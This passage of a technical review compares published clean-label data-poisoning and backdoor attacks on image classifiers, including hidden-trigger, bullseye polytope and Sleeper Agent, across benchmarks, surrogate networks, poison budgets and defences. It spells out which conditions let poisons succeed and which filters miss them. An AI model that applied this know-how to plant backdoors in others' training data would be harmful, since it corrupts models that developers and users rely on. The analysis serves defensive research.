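The averages also hide large differences between pairs of classes. On ResNet50, the attack got slot machines classified as Australian terriers only 6% of the time and hot dogs classified as toy shops 60% of the time. On ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, the rates for the same two pairs were 56% and 60%. PatchConv's results ranged from 6% to 80%. Subramanya and colleagues attribute the spread to how similar the two classes are, and note that results in the original AlexNet experiments varied about as widely. But slot machines and terriers were equally dissimilar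 for both networks, so how each network represents the two classes must matter too. An attack with an average success rate of 50% could therefore work nearly every time on some pairs and almost never on others.

### Conditions that favoured the attacker

In the main experiment of Saha and colleagues, the attacker and victim used the same architecture and the same weights, and the attacker matched pictures in the layer whose output the victim used to train the final layer. No test changed one of these three conditions while keeping the others, so the results cannot establish which of them the attack needs. An attacker who knew that a developer would use AlexNet, but not which trained copy, might do almost as well or might fail completely.

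The experiments also used images similar to those the networks had been trained on. Saha and colleagues drew their classes from ImageNet, on which the extractor had been trained, and so did Shafahi and colleagues in their frozen-feature experiment. Developers usually fine-tune a network because the new task differs from the old one. Frozen features would not change in that case either, so a collision should hold, but these experiments did not test whether poisons would be as easy to make for images unlike the network's training data.

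Most of the tests had only two classes, so every misclassified source image counted as a successful attack. The attack also worked with twenty classes, but most of Saha and colleagues' findings on the number of poisons, trigger size and retrained layers come from two-class tests.

The attacker also supplied a large part of the target class, one picture in nine in the main test and one in three with 400 poisons. This share can look much smaller when it is given as a percentage of a large dataset. Subramanya and colleagues describe their 600 poisons as 0.05% of ImageNet, but an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures, so the poisons made up nearly a third of the target class. To match that, an attacker would need to place hundreds of pictures where a developer would collect them for one particular class.

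### Filters for the training data

A developer who suspects poisoning can try to remove the poisons before training the final model. Saha and colleagues tested their attack against one such filter, spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry had designed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) for poisons with a visible trigger and a false label.

The filter trains a network on the suspect data and computes the features of every picture in a class. It then finds the direction in which those features vary most, and scores each picture by its squared distance from the class average in that direction. If the developer expects at most 100 poisons in the class, the filter removes the 150 pictures with the highest scores, and the developer trains a new network on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the filter often removed every poison.

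Tran and colleagues prove that the approach works if the poisons lie far enough from the clean pictures in feature space. Their condition is

$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\alpha}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of the clean pictures and the poisons, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the class. For the one-in-nine share in the main test of Saha and colleagues, the two averages would have to be more than seven standard deviations apart. The filter can work with less separation, but then it has no guarantee.

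In eight of the ten pairs, the filter found none of the hidden-trigger attack's 100 poisons. Tran and colleagues expect a large gap because a visible trigger helps the network predict the false label, so training strengthens the network's response to it. That reasoning does not apply here, because the features are frozen and training cannot widen the gap.

A more sensitive filter could still detect the poisons, because the collision sets them apart from typical pictures of the target class. Pan and colleagues tested several filters on the same attack, again with only the last layer trained, and with 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. One of these filters, Beatrix, checks for unusual correlations among a picture's features. Another, their own ASSET, trains a detector to respond in opposite ways to a small set of trusted pictures and to the suspect data.

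| Filter | Poisons found, CIFAR-10 | Success rate afterwards, CIFAR-10 | Poisons found, STL-10 | Success rate afterwards, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56.4% | | 68.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.6% | 16.9% | 25.6% | 49.6% |
| Beatrix | 89.6% | 5.5% | 89.2% | 8.9% |
| ASSET | 95.6% | 3.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |

Spectral signatures did better here than in the original test, though still poorly on STL-10. The reason for the improvement is unclear, because the networks, the pictures and the number of classes all differed from those of Saha and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, removing about half the poisons cut the attack's success rate by more than two thirds, so a filter can be useful even if it misses many poisons. Beatrix and ASSET got better results, but both had 1,000 pictures that the developer knew to be clean. On STL-10, Beatrix also discarded 13.5% of the clean training pictures, while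 ASSET discarded 0.2%.

Filters for the triggerless collision attack have been just as inconsistent. Deep k-NN removes a picture if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbors in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports that the filter caught 799 of 800 poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean pictures. In the retest by Han and colleagues, it caught on average between 34 and 115 of 500 poisons.

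Their own filter, SAGE, found at least 489 on average. It compares each picture with 22 that an expert has already checked, which must include two confirmed poisons. Finding those two may be the hard part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels.

A developer can also look for the trigger when the model is in use, since the attacker must include it in the input then. Subramanya and colleagues computed which part of each test picture most influenced the classifier's decision and covered that part with a black square. On ViT-Base, this cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 16.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 79.0% to 76.9%. The influence maps highlighted the trigger even though no training picture had contained it.

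The same defence failed on ResNet50, where the maps seldom pointed to the trigger. The attack's success rate rose from 34.8% to 37.2%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by about ten points. The main version of the defence also assumes that the developer knows roughly how large the trigger is, although squares of other sizes still gave some protection on ViT-Base.

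## Benchmarks that change one condition at a time

Researchers tested the original attacks on different networks and datasets, with different triggers and limits on the poisons, so comparing their success rates cannot show which conditions an attack needs. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated four clean-label attacks as faithfully as they could and then changed one condition at a time. Two are backdoor attacks, the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues and the visible-trigger attack of Turner and colleagues. The other two, feature collision and convex polytope, have no trigger and target a single test image.

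Most tests had 100 trials. For each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly chose one of ten trained copies of the network, a pair of classes and the pictures to alter. The original papers used 30 trials for feature collision and 50 for convex polytope, always on the same pretrained networks, and ten for the hidden-trigger attack on CIFAR-10. A trial either succeeds or fails, so a success rate $p$ from $N$ trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With 100 trials, the standard error is at most five percentage points, and two tests can easily differ by ten points by chance alone.

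### What weakens the hidden-trigger attack

In the recreated set-up, the victim trained a new final layer for an AlexNet pretrained on CIFAR-10, using the same 50,000 pictures, 800 of them now poisoned. The attacker had access to the victim's feature extractor and used an 8-by-8-pixel patch as the trigger, covering about 6% of a picture. The attack succeeded 69% of the time.

| Condition changed | Hidden trigger | Visible trigger | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
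|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recreated set-up) | 69% | 86% | 92% | 88% |
| Poisons limited to 8/255 | 59% | 10% | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning data disjoint | 25% | 2% | 16% | 100% |
| Victim uses a ResNet-18 | 18% | 80% | 4% | 88% |
| Ordinary data augmentation | 11% | 1% | 51% | 12% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 2% | 86% | 4% | 16% |

Halving the permitted change to the poisons, to 8 steps of colour, lowered the hidden-trigger attack's success by ten points, which could be chance. Saha and colleagues also found that this limit mattered little. Feature collision's success collapsed under the tighter limit, probably because the recreated version of the attack blends a faint copy of the test picture into the poisons, and 8 steps leave hardly any room for one.

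The test with disjoint data represents realistic transfer learning, in which a developer fine-tunes on pictures the network has never seen, but it changed two conditions at once. It used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 other classes, for pretraining, and it replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18, a more modern network. Its 25% looks like a large drop from baseline, but the fairer comparison is with the 18% for a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10. By that comparison, the hidden-trigger attack did no worse with disjoint data, and both triggerless attacks did better. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for transfer learning may benefit from the more realistic set-up, which is hard to reconcile with the drops from baseline in their table unless ResNet-18 is the reference. The overlap between pretraining and fine-tuning data in the original experiments therefore does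 not seem to explain the attacks' success.

The choice of network mattered much more. The attack's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used a ResNet-18, apparently with poisons made for that network. It fell to 2% when the attacker made the poisons on AlexNet and the victim still used a ResNet-18, so the gap between 18% and 2% comes from the attacker's choice of surrogate. A network with no backdoor would make the attacker's chosen mistake about 2% of the time through ordinary error.

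Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the pictures, in this case cropped and mirrored ones. Developers use it to improve accuracy, and it raised this AlexNet's accuracy on clean pictures from 77% to 84%. With augmentation in pretraining, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded only 11% of the time, probably because an extractor trained on such copies responds less to the exact pixel patterns that a collision depends on.

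The visible-trigger attack has almost the opposite weaknesses. Its baseline success rate was 86%, even though the victim was trained from random weights and had a different architecture from the attacker's surrogate. But augmentation cut its success to 1%. The trigger in this test was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner. Random crops can remove the patch and mirroring moves it to the other side, so the network may seldom see it where it will appear later. The attack also depended heavily on the patch's appearance, succeeding only 2% of the time with the hidden-trigger attack's patch shrunk to the same size.

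A bigger trigger helped both backdoor attacks. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 20% of the time with a 3-by-3-pixel patch, 33% with a 5-by-5 patch, and 69% with the 8-by-8 patch used in the baseline. The 5-by-5 patch covers about 2% of the picture, close to the share the trigger covered in the original ImageNet experiments of Saha and colleagues. Relative to the picture, the baseline patch is about three times as large as the original trigger.

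The baseline is also in some doubt. Two versions of the paper report the same 25% success rate for disjoint data, but one gives the fall from the baseline as 44 points and the other as 34. A 34-point fall implies a baseline of 59%, the success rate under the tighter limit on the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues may have run several of the hidden-trigger tests under that limit, in which case the limit would account for about ten points of each fall. The falls to 25% and below would still be large.

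### A common test for fine-tuning

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. The victim freezes a feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 250 from each class. The attacker can alter 25 of these pictures by at most 8/255, and a trigger can cover 5 by 5 pixels. The attacker always prepares the poisons on the same ResNet-18, which is also the victim's frozen network in the white-box test. In the black-box test, the victim uses VGG11 or MobileNetV2 instead, and the score is the average of the two.

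A parallel version uses TinyImageNet, which has small pictures in 200 classes. The victim's extractor is pretrained on half of the classes, the fine-tuning data come from the other half, and the attacker can alter 250 pictures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | 10.0% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
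| Visible trigger | 5.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| Convex polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 100.0% | 10.5% |

Bullseye polytope, which has no trigger, shows how much an attack can gain from having the victim's extractor. It is a refinement of convex polytope, and both try to surround the test picture $x_t$ with poisons $p_1,\dots,p_J$ in feature space, so that

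$$\varphi(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j\,\varphi(p_j), \qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j=1$$

where $\varphi$ is again the feature extractor. The test picture's features are then a weighted average of the poisons' features. Suppose a two-class final layer gives every poison a positive score $w\cdot\varphi(p_j)+b$, which means that it has learned the poisons' labels. The test picture's score is the same weighted average of those scores, so it must be positive too. No single poison has to match the test picture, and bullseye polytope also tries to keep the picture near the middle of the group, which leaves some room for error. But all of this holds only in the extractor where the attacker arranged the poisons. On other networks, success dropped from 85% to 8.5%.

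The hidden-trigger attack had a success rate of about 10% whether or not the victim used the attacker's extractor. It barely worked even when the victim did, so the similar rates don't show that the attack transfers well. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on this much clean data misclassifies about 20% of test pictures. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would choose the attacker's class about 2% of the time without any poisoning, and a patch over part of the picture could raise that figure.

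The benchmark combines several conditions that had weakened the attack when tested separately: a ResNet-18, augmentation in pretraining, a smaller trigger and a tighter limit on how much the poison images can be altered. It also allows far fewer poisons. The 10% result therefore suggests how the attack performs against an ordinary training routine, but it cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

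The paper gives inconsistent results for the hidden-trigger attack. Its main comparison lists 10.0% in the white-box test and 9.5% in the black-box test, while a fuller table in the appendix lists 2.0% and 4.0%. The appendix figures are also lower for three of the other attacks. This report uses the higher pair because it matches the online leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain, and because the 10.0% recurs in a separate test of dataset size. However, the leaderboard differs from the paper on feature collision in the black-box TinyImageNet test, listing 32.0% where both of the paper's tables have 2.0%. In both pairs of figures, the hidden-trigger attack is weak with and without the victim's extractor.

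The black-box victims differed from the attacker's model in both architecture and weights, so bullseye polytope's sharp drop in success against them doesn't prove that attacker and victim must share weights. Separating the two factors would require a grey-box test, in which the victim uses the same ResNet-18 architecture as the attacker but with independently trained weights.

The benchmark's tests of training from scratch show that architecture alone can make a large difference. In these tests, the victim always starts from random weights, which the attacker never has. Witches' Brew, a triggerless attack that uses gradient matching, succeeded 45% of the time on a ResNet-18, the architecture of the attacker's surrogate, but 25% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Differences in architecture could also explain some of bullseye polytope's fall. In the from-scratch tests, the hidden-trigger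 attack averaged 2.7% success across the same three networks, as expected for an attack that needs a particular set of features.

### Poisons made on several networks

An attacker who does not know the victim's network can prepare the poisons on several networks at once. A poison that produces the desired features in all of them must rely on responses they share, so it is more likely to work on another network. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in the CIFAR-10 benchmark with larger budgets, keeping the training set at 2,500 pictures.

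| Attack and number of networks | Poisons | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, one | 50 | 23% | 7% |
| Feature collision, one | 250 | 93% | 17% |
| Feature collision, several | 50 | 17% | 19.5% |
| Feature collision, several | 250 | 79% | 69% |
| Convex polytope, one | 250 | 49% | 5% |
| Convex polytope, several | 250 | 47% | 37% |
| Hidden trigger, one | 50 | 7% | 7% |
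| Hidden trigger, one | 250 | 10% | 6% |

With 250 poisons, the extra networks raised feature collision's black-box success from 17% to 69%, while its white-box success fell by 14 points. So the attacker does not always need the victim's weights, even for an attack based on matching features, but does need control over much of the data. The fine-tuning set has 250 pictures per class, and the poisons all come from one class, so the attacker had altered every picture in that class. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even 25 out of 250 a large budget in practice. With 50 poisons, a fifth of the class, the same method succeeded only 19.5% of the time.

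They describe the gains from a larger budget as almost always small. That is wrong for feature collision, but it fits the hidden-trigger attack, which stayed at 10% or below throughout. Extra poisons clearly helped in Saha and colleagues' experiments, though, so they may help only where the collision already works reasonably well. The comparison does not include hidden-trigger poisons made on several networks, so it is unclear whether a backdoor would gain as much from using several networks as feature collision did.

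### Why a percentage budget misleads

The tests in which Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1% while enlarging the training set otherwise followed each attack's recreated set-up.

| Poisons | Training pictures | Hidden trigger | Visible trigger | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 26% | 6% | 46% | 100% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 50% | 10% | 63% | 88% |
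| 200 | 20,000 | 56% | 4% | 76% | 76% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 59% | 30% | 72% | 55% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 53% | 92% | 78% | 26% |

At 1%, then, the visible-trigger attack can be nearly useless or succeed nine times out of ten, and convex polytope can succeed every time or mostly fail. Their ranking in a test on 500 images would be the reverse of their ranking in a test on 50,000.

The percentage depends on both the number of poisons and the amount of clean data, which can have opposite effects. The visible-trigger attack seems to need a few hundred poisons before a network trained from scratch learns the trigger reliably. Clean data helps to fix the decision boundary around the picture that a triggerless attacker wants the model to misclassify. For the convex polytope attack, the extra clean pictures may have outweighed the extra poisons. The hidden-trigger attack improved at first and then levelled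 off.

Even these patterns depend on the set-up. Under the benchmark's conditions, again at a constant 1% poisoning rate, the hidden-trigger attack scored 1% with 5 poisons, 10% with 25 and between 2% and 4% with 50 to 500. The published benchmark uses 25 poisons, the number that gave the attack its best result in this series.

### Later retests

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, reran the CIFAR-10 benchmark and got similar results. The hidden-trigger attack scored 5.0% in the white-box test and 7.5% in the black-box test, and bullseye polytope scored 100% and 8%. They objected to the benchmark's small fine-tuning set, which left their models only about 70% accurate. A model that inaccurate may misclassify the attacker's picture even without the poisons.

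They therefore repeated the attacks with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 poisons and a looser limit of 16/255. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, but the hidden-trigger attack still succeeded only 7.0% of the time when the attacker had the victim's network and 4.0% when the attacker didn't. At that accuracy, a model should give a particular wrong answer by chance less than 1% of the time, so the poisons probably had some effect. The visible-trigger attack, whose test images also carry a patch, succeeded 1.0% of the time in both tests. Bullseye polytope again succeeded 100% of the time with the victim's network and 8% without it.

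Another test by Hong and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of weights from that of architecture. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image dataset, while the attacker apparently still used poisons made on the original ResNet-18. The two architectures differed only in the number of features they produce. Bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 4%, so the attack can fail even when the architecture family stays the same. The success rate of Sleeper Agent, the gradient-matching backdoor attack, hardly changed, at 34% and 35%.

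That test was meant to find more accurate starting points for defended models, not to provide a controlled comparison of weights. The pretraining data changed too, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93.5% to 85.2% in the bullseye polytope runs. The test is still better evidence than the original benchmark that feature-based attacks depend on the starting weights, because every black-box victim in that benchmark had a different architecture. There is no similar result for the hidden-trigger attack, which Hong and colleagues dropped from their later tests because it had proved weak.

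The attack looks much stronger on networks pretrained on ImageNet. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) extended their group's earlier tests with frozen features to a seventh network. They also compared the hidden-trigger attack with two others, including Gu and colleagues' BadNets, which uses a visible trigger and false labels.

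| Pretrained network | Hidden trigger | BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 69.6% |
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 56.2% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 46.2% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 52.4% |
| ResMLP | 23.2% | 27.0% |

The hidden-trigger attack, which hides the trigger and keeps the labels correct, scored at most 18 points below BadNets, and on CaiT it scored higher. The gap is probably narrow because the feature extractor was frozen. BadNets works best when the whole network can be trained to detect the trigger, but here the final layer could use only the features the extractor already produced.

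Subramanya and colleagues also changed only one part of ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. They replaced its attention layers, which let the network weigh each part of a picture against the others, with the simpler mixing layers of ResMLP. After they trained both versions on ImageNet, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 56.2% of the time on the original and 37.4% on the modified one. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%. So the extractor's design affects the attack even when the attacker has its exact weights.

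An attack that scores 10% or less on the CIFAR-10 benchmark can succeed between 23% and 82% of the time against modern pretrained networks on ImageNet. The ImageNet tests favoured the attacker in several ways. The 600 poisons made up nearly a third of the target class, compared with a tenth in the benchmark. The larger images also gave the attacker many more pixels to change under the same limit per pixel, and the pretraining and fine-tuning data both came from ImageNet. However, augmentation in pretraining, which is standard for such networks, did not stop the attack, so the fall from 69% to 11% on the small AlexNet should not be taken as a general rule.

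Stronger augmentation during fine-tuning may still help. When Subramanya and colleagues trained ViT-Base with the most influential parts of each training picture left out, the attack's success fell from 61.4% to 42.0%, and accuracy on clean source-class pictures rose. Covering those parts with a black square instead lowered success only slightly, to 59.0%. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) tested mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures, against a triggerless attack on CIFAR-10. Mixup reduced the attack's success from 70% to 40% but did not stop it.

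Averages over random pictures and classes can also hide large differences in success rate. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a triggerless gradient-matching attack on 100 airplane pictures, targeting each of the nine other classes for every picture, with eight trials per combination of picture and class. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack worked every time for 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them. Pictures that were hard for a clean model to classify during training were generally easier to attack.

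Xu and colleagues left out backdoors, and they say the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends largely on the choice of trigger. But hidden-trigger results also vary widely between pairs of classes. The CIFAR-10 benchmark's 10% is an average over random pairs, so it could include a few pairs on which the attack would usually work.

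## Experiments in which the victim's weights are unknown

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) added a grey-box test to the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which had none. It tested the benchmark's poisons, which were made on one ResNet-18, on a second ResNet-18 with different weights and on four networks with different architectures. Every victim had frozen features.

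| Attack | Attacker's own ResNet-18 | Another ResNet-18 | Four other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 10% | 6% to 9% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 4% to 8% |
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 4% to 7% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 6% | 3% to 14% |
| Visible trigger | 5% | 5% | 4% to 7% |

For bullseye polytope, changing the weights alone cut success from 85% to 10%, and also changing the architecture lowered it by at most four more points. An attacker who prepares these poisons on a single network therefore needs the victim's weights, and knowing only the architecture hardly helps. The hidden-trigger attack's scores are too low to support the same conclusion, because with 100 trials per test, a fall from 10% to 6% could easily be chance.

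### Poisons made on many networks

Both polytope attacks do much better when the attacker uses many surrogate models. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the convex polytope attack for attackers who have no access to the victim's network. Its main test used 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures.

Zhu and colleagues then attacked eight victims. Six had the same architectures as the surrogates but different weights (grey-box tests), and two had architectures that no surrogate shared. All the networks had been trained on the same 48,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Each victim was then fine-tuned on 500 other pictures, including five poisoned ships, and the attacker wanted it to classify a particular frog as a ship. Zhu and colleagues repeated this for 50 frogs. For victims fine-tuned end to end, they used 12 surrogates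 from four architectures, so four of the eight victims had an architecture that no surrogate shared.

Aghakhani and colleagues reran these tests with both attacks but stopped the end-to-end runs earlier to save time. The gains in the last column are therefore relative to their own convex polytope results, and adding them to the middle column would be a mistake.

| Victim | Convex polytope | Gain from bullseye polytope |
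|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, familiar and unfamiliar architectures | Near or above 50% on most of the eight | About 7 to 8 points on average |
| End-to-end, familiar architecture | Above 60% on all four | 10 to 50 points |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar architecture | Very low on GoogLeNet | About 24 points on three networks, none on GoogLeNet |

So the attack can work without shared weights, even when the victim retrains every layer. But in this end-to-end setting, it almost never succeeded when the poisons surrounded the frog only in the network's final features. This version failed every time on ResNet50, although the surrogates included ResNet50s. The attack succeeded more often when the poisons surrounded the frog at several depths of the network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a whole network generalises well enough to tell the frog from the altered ships after retraining, while its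 earlier layers on their own do not.

These victims were also easy cases of end-to-end fine-tuning. They were fine-tuned with a small learning rate on a few hundred pictures of classes they could already recognize, so their features probably changed little. A developer who adapts a network to a new task would probably change the features more.

The attacker also had the victim's pretraining data, which may partly substitute for shared weights. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates and the victims on separate halves of the data, the success rates of both attacks fell to between 20% and 25% against frozen features. Networks trained on the same images seem to develop features similar enough for some poisons to transfer. The pretraining data of popular public models is often public, so a real attacker may have it too.

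Bullseye polytope succeeded more often with more poisons. In shortened runs against frozen features, its success rate averaged 42.5% with five poisons, 57.8% with ten and 75% with 25. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the attack mostly failed when the fine-tuning data contained real frogs very close to the target frog. Those images kept the target classified as a frog, and the network sometimes classified a few of the poisons as frogs too. Extra poisons could outnumber the real frogs. Allowing larger changes to the poisons made little difference beyond a certain point, but tighter limits lowered the success rate. Five poisons succeeded 33% of the time at a limit of roughly 8/255, compared with 42.5% at the usual limit of about 25/255, which left visible noise.

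Testing on frogs and ships slightly overstated how well the attack works in general. An improved version of bullseye polytope averaged 40.8% success across all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 47.3% for frogs and ships.

Neither attack has a trigger, but one experiment came closer to a backdoor by targeting an object instead of a single picture. Aghakhani and colleagues made poisons from a few photographs of a car and tested them on photographs from other angles. With frozen features, using five photographs gave a success rate of 49.6% on the unseen angles, over 16 points higher than using one. With end-to-end fine-tuning, one photograph gave 51%. Making an attack work on one car from several angles is still much easier than making a trigger, such as a sticker, work on every stop sign.

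The deep k-NN filter stopped bullseye polytope when the developer compared each picture with enough neighbours. It removed essentially all the poisons, whether there were five or ten, along with about 21 clean pictures out of 500. The filter becomes unreliable if the poisons outnumber the real pictures of the class under attack. A simpler filter discards the pictures farthest from their class average. Against 25 poisons, discarding 40% of the fine-tuning data this way lowered the attack's success only from 75% to 70%.

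### Victims that start from random weights

When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker and victim share no starting weights, so feature collision has no known features to target. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping et al., 2020) found that it never succeeded in this setting. The paper's own triggerless attack estimates how the poisons would affect a network a few training steps later, and averages this over many networks at different stages of training. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes.

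Transfer between architectures was uneven. Poisons made on a ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on two other networks, but poisons made on a VGG13 did much worse on a ResNet20. With as little as 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack also succeeded more than 15% of the time against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose architecture and training routine are secret. Huang and colleagues also tested fine-tuned victims and reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among 50,000 pictures, but they gave the attacker and the victim the same pretrained network, so that result belongs with the white-box experiments.

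Sleeper Agent achieves something similar with a hidden trigger. Souri and colleagues altered 500 CIFAR-10 pictures by at most 16/255. These pictures made up 1% of the training set and 10% of the target class. None contained the trigger, an 8-by-8-pixel patch. The victim then trained from new random weights.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with the victim's architecture | 85.3% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
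| One ResNet-18 | | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| MobileNetV2s and ResNet-34s | 70.3% | | 46.5% |
| Four networks, none with the victim's architecture | 63.1% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Six networks, some with the victim's architecture | 68.5% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

Here an attacker who knows only the architecture does very well, unlike the attacker with a single surrogate in the bullseye polytope test. When the attacker doesn't know the architecture, success falls to about 30% with one surrogate but averages 54% to 58% with several. The benefit of using several surrogates may be larger than this difference, because Souri and colleagues retrained the surrogates on the poisons in the first two rows but not in the others.

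The success rate also depends on the direction of transfer. Poisons made on a VGG11 worked 57.5% of the time on a ResNet-18, but poisons made on a ResNet-18 worked only 32.0% of the time on a VGG11. A 30% average for unknown architectures is therefore a poor estimate for any particular pair.

On a ResNet-18, choosing pictures with large gradients and retraining the surrogate together raised the attack's success rate from 34.0% to 85.3%, while either one alone gave about 60%. Souri and colleagues also found that, during the victim's training, the poisons' gradients agreed much better with the attacker's in the successful attack than in the weaker version, as the gradient-matching argument implies. Using four surrogates of the same architecture added about three percentage points to the full attack's success rate.

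The Sleeper Agent paper compares its attack with two older clean-label backdoors on victims trained from scratch, using the same classes and limits. The average attack success rate over the three architectures was 4.1% for the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, 3.7% for the visible-trigger attack of Turner and colleagues, and 80.5% for Sleeper Agent.

### How reliable Sleeper Agent is

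Results varied widely between runs. Souri and colleagues report that most runs in the main ResNet-18 test passed 95%, but the average was 85.3%, so some did far worse. In a similar test with randomly generated triggers, the average over 24 runs was 82.1% with a standard error of 5.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. Souri and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the choice of classes, since a large object can dominate a picture even with the trigger on it.

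Success also depends heavily on how much the attacker can change. On a ResNet-18, it fell from about 85% with 500 poisons to 72.5% with 250, 49.8% with 100 and 24.7% with 50. Halving the permitted change to 8/255 while keeping 500 poisons lowered it to 37.3%. Looser limits can leave visible marks, so 37% may be a better estimate than 85% for an attack that has to get past a careful checker.

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 41% on a MobileNetV2, again with surrogates of the victim's architecture. Success on the ResNet-18 dropped to 28% at the 8/255 limit and to 27.3% with 250 poisons instead of the usual 500. The 500 poisons were 0.05% of the training data but more than a third of their class.

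The attack can also work when its poisons are spread across classes. When Souri and colleagues drew them from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attack succeeded 41.9% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 66.5% with 3%. Limiting how many pictures of one class come from a single source would therefore make the attack harder but not impossible.

They also tested a range of defences on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

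| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.3% | 92.3% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes pictures with unusual features | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | Groups pictures by the network's responses and removes suspicious ones | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| Differentially private training | Limits the influence of each picture and adds noise | 13.1% | 70.0% |
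| Mixup | Blends pairs of training pictures | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on deliberately distorted pictures | 52.8% | 88.6% |
| STRIP | Rejects test pictures whose class stays the same when other pictures are laid over them | 62.7% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, middle setting | Removes suspect neurons | 27.9% | 71.8% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, longest run | Makes the network unlearn suspect pictures | 59.5% | 64.6% |

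The defences that brought the attack's success rate below 30% all reduced accuracy by about 20 points or more, which few developers would accept. Spectral signatures offered the best trade-off. It more than halved the success rate and reduced accuracy by about two points, but the remaining 37% success rate is still a serious problem. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, did not identify the backdoored class in any run.

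### Everyday objects as triggers

None of the Sleeper Agent victims was a fine-tuned model. The more recent *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) tests hidden triggers on fine-tuned victims and replaces the digital patch with a real object. The researchers photographed volunteers wearing sunglasses or a fake beard, and cats with a tennis ball or a phone. The attacker wanted a face-recognition model to mistake one person in sunglasses for another person, or an animal classifier to mistake a cat with a tennis ball for a koala.

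The attacker poisoned 26 to 30 pictures, a tenth of the target class, by making small changes to their pixels. The pictures had correct labels and did not contain the object. The attacker knew the victim's architecture and had access to the training data. The victims were a ResNet50 pretrained on faces and a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet.

Dao and colleagues tested an improved version of Sleeper Agent, which uses gradient matching, and a form of feature matching that brings the poisons' average features close to those of the triggered photographs.

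| Trigger | Gradient matching, frozen | Gradient matching, end-to-end | Feature matching, frozen | Feature matching, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 95.2% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 95.1% | 75.3% | 93.7% | 59.2% |
| Phone | 87.1% | 61.5% | 87.7% | 32.2% |

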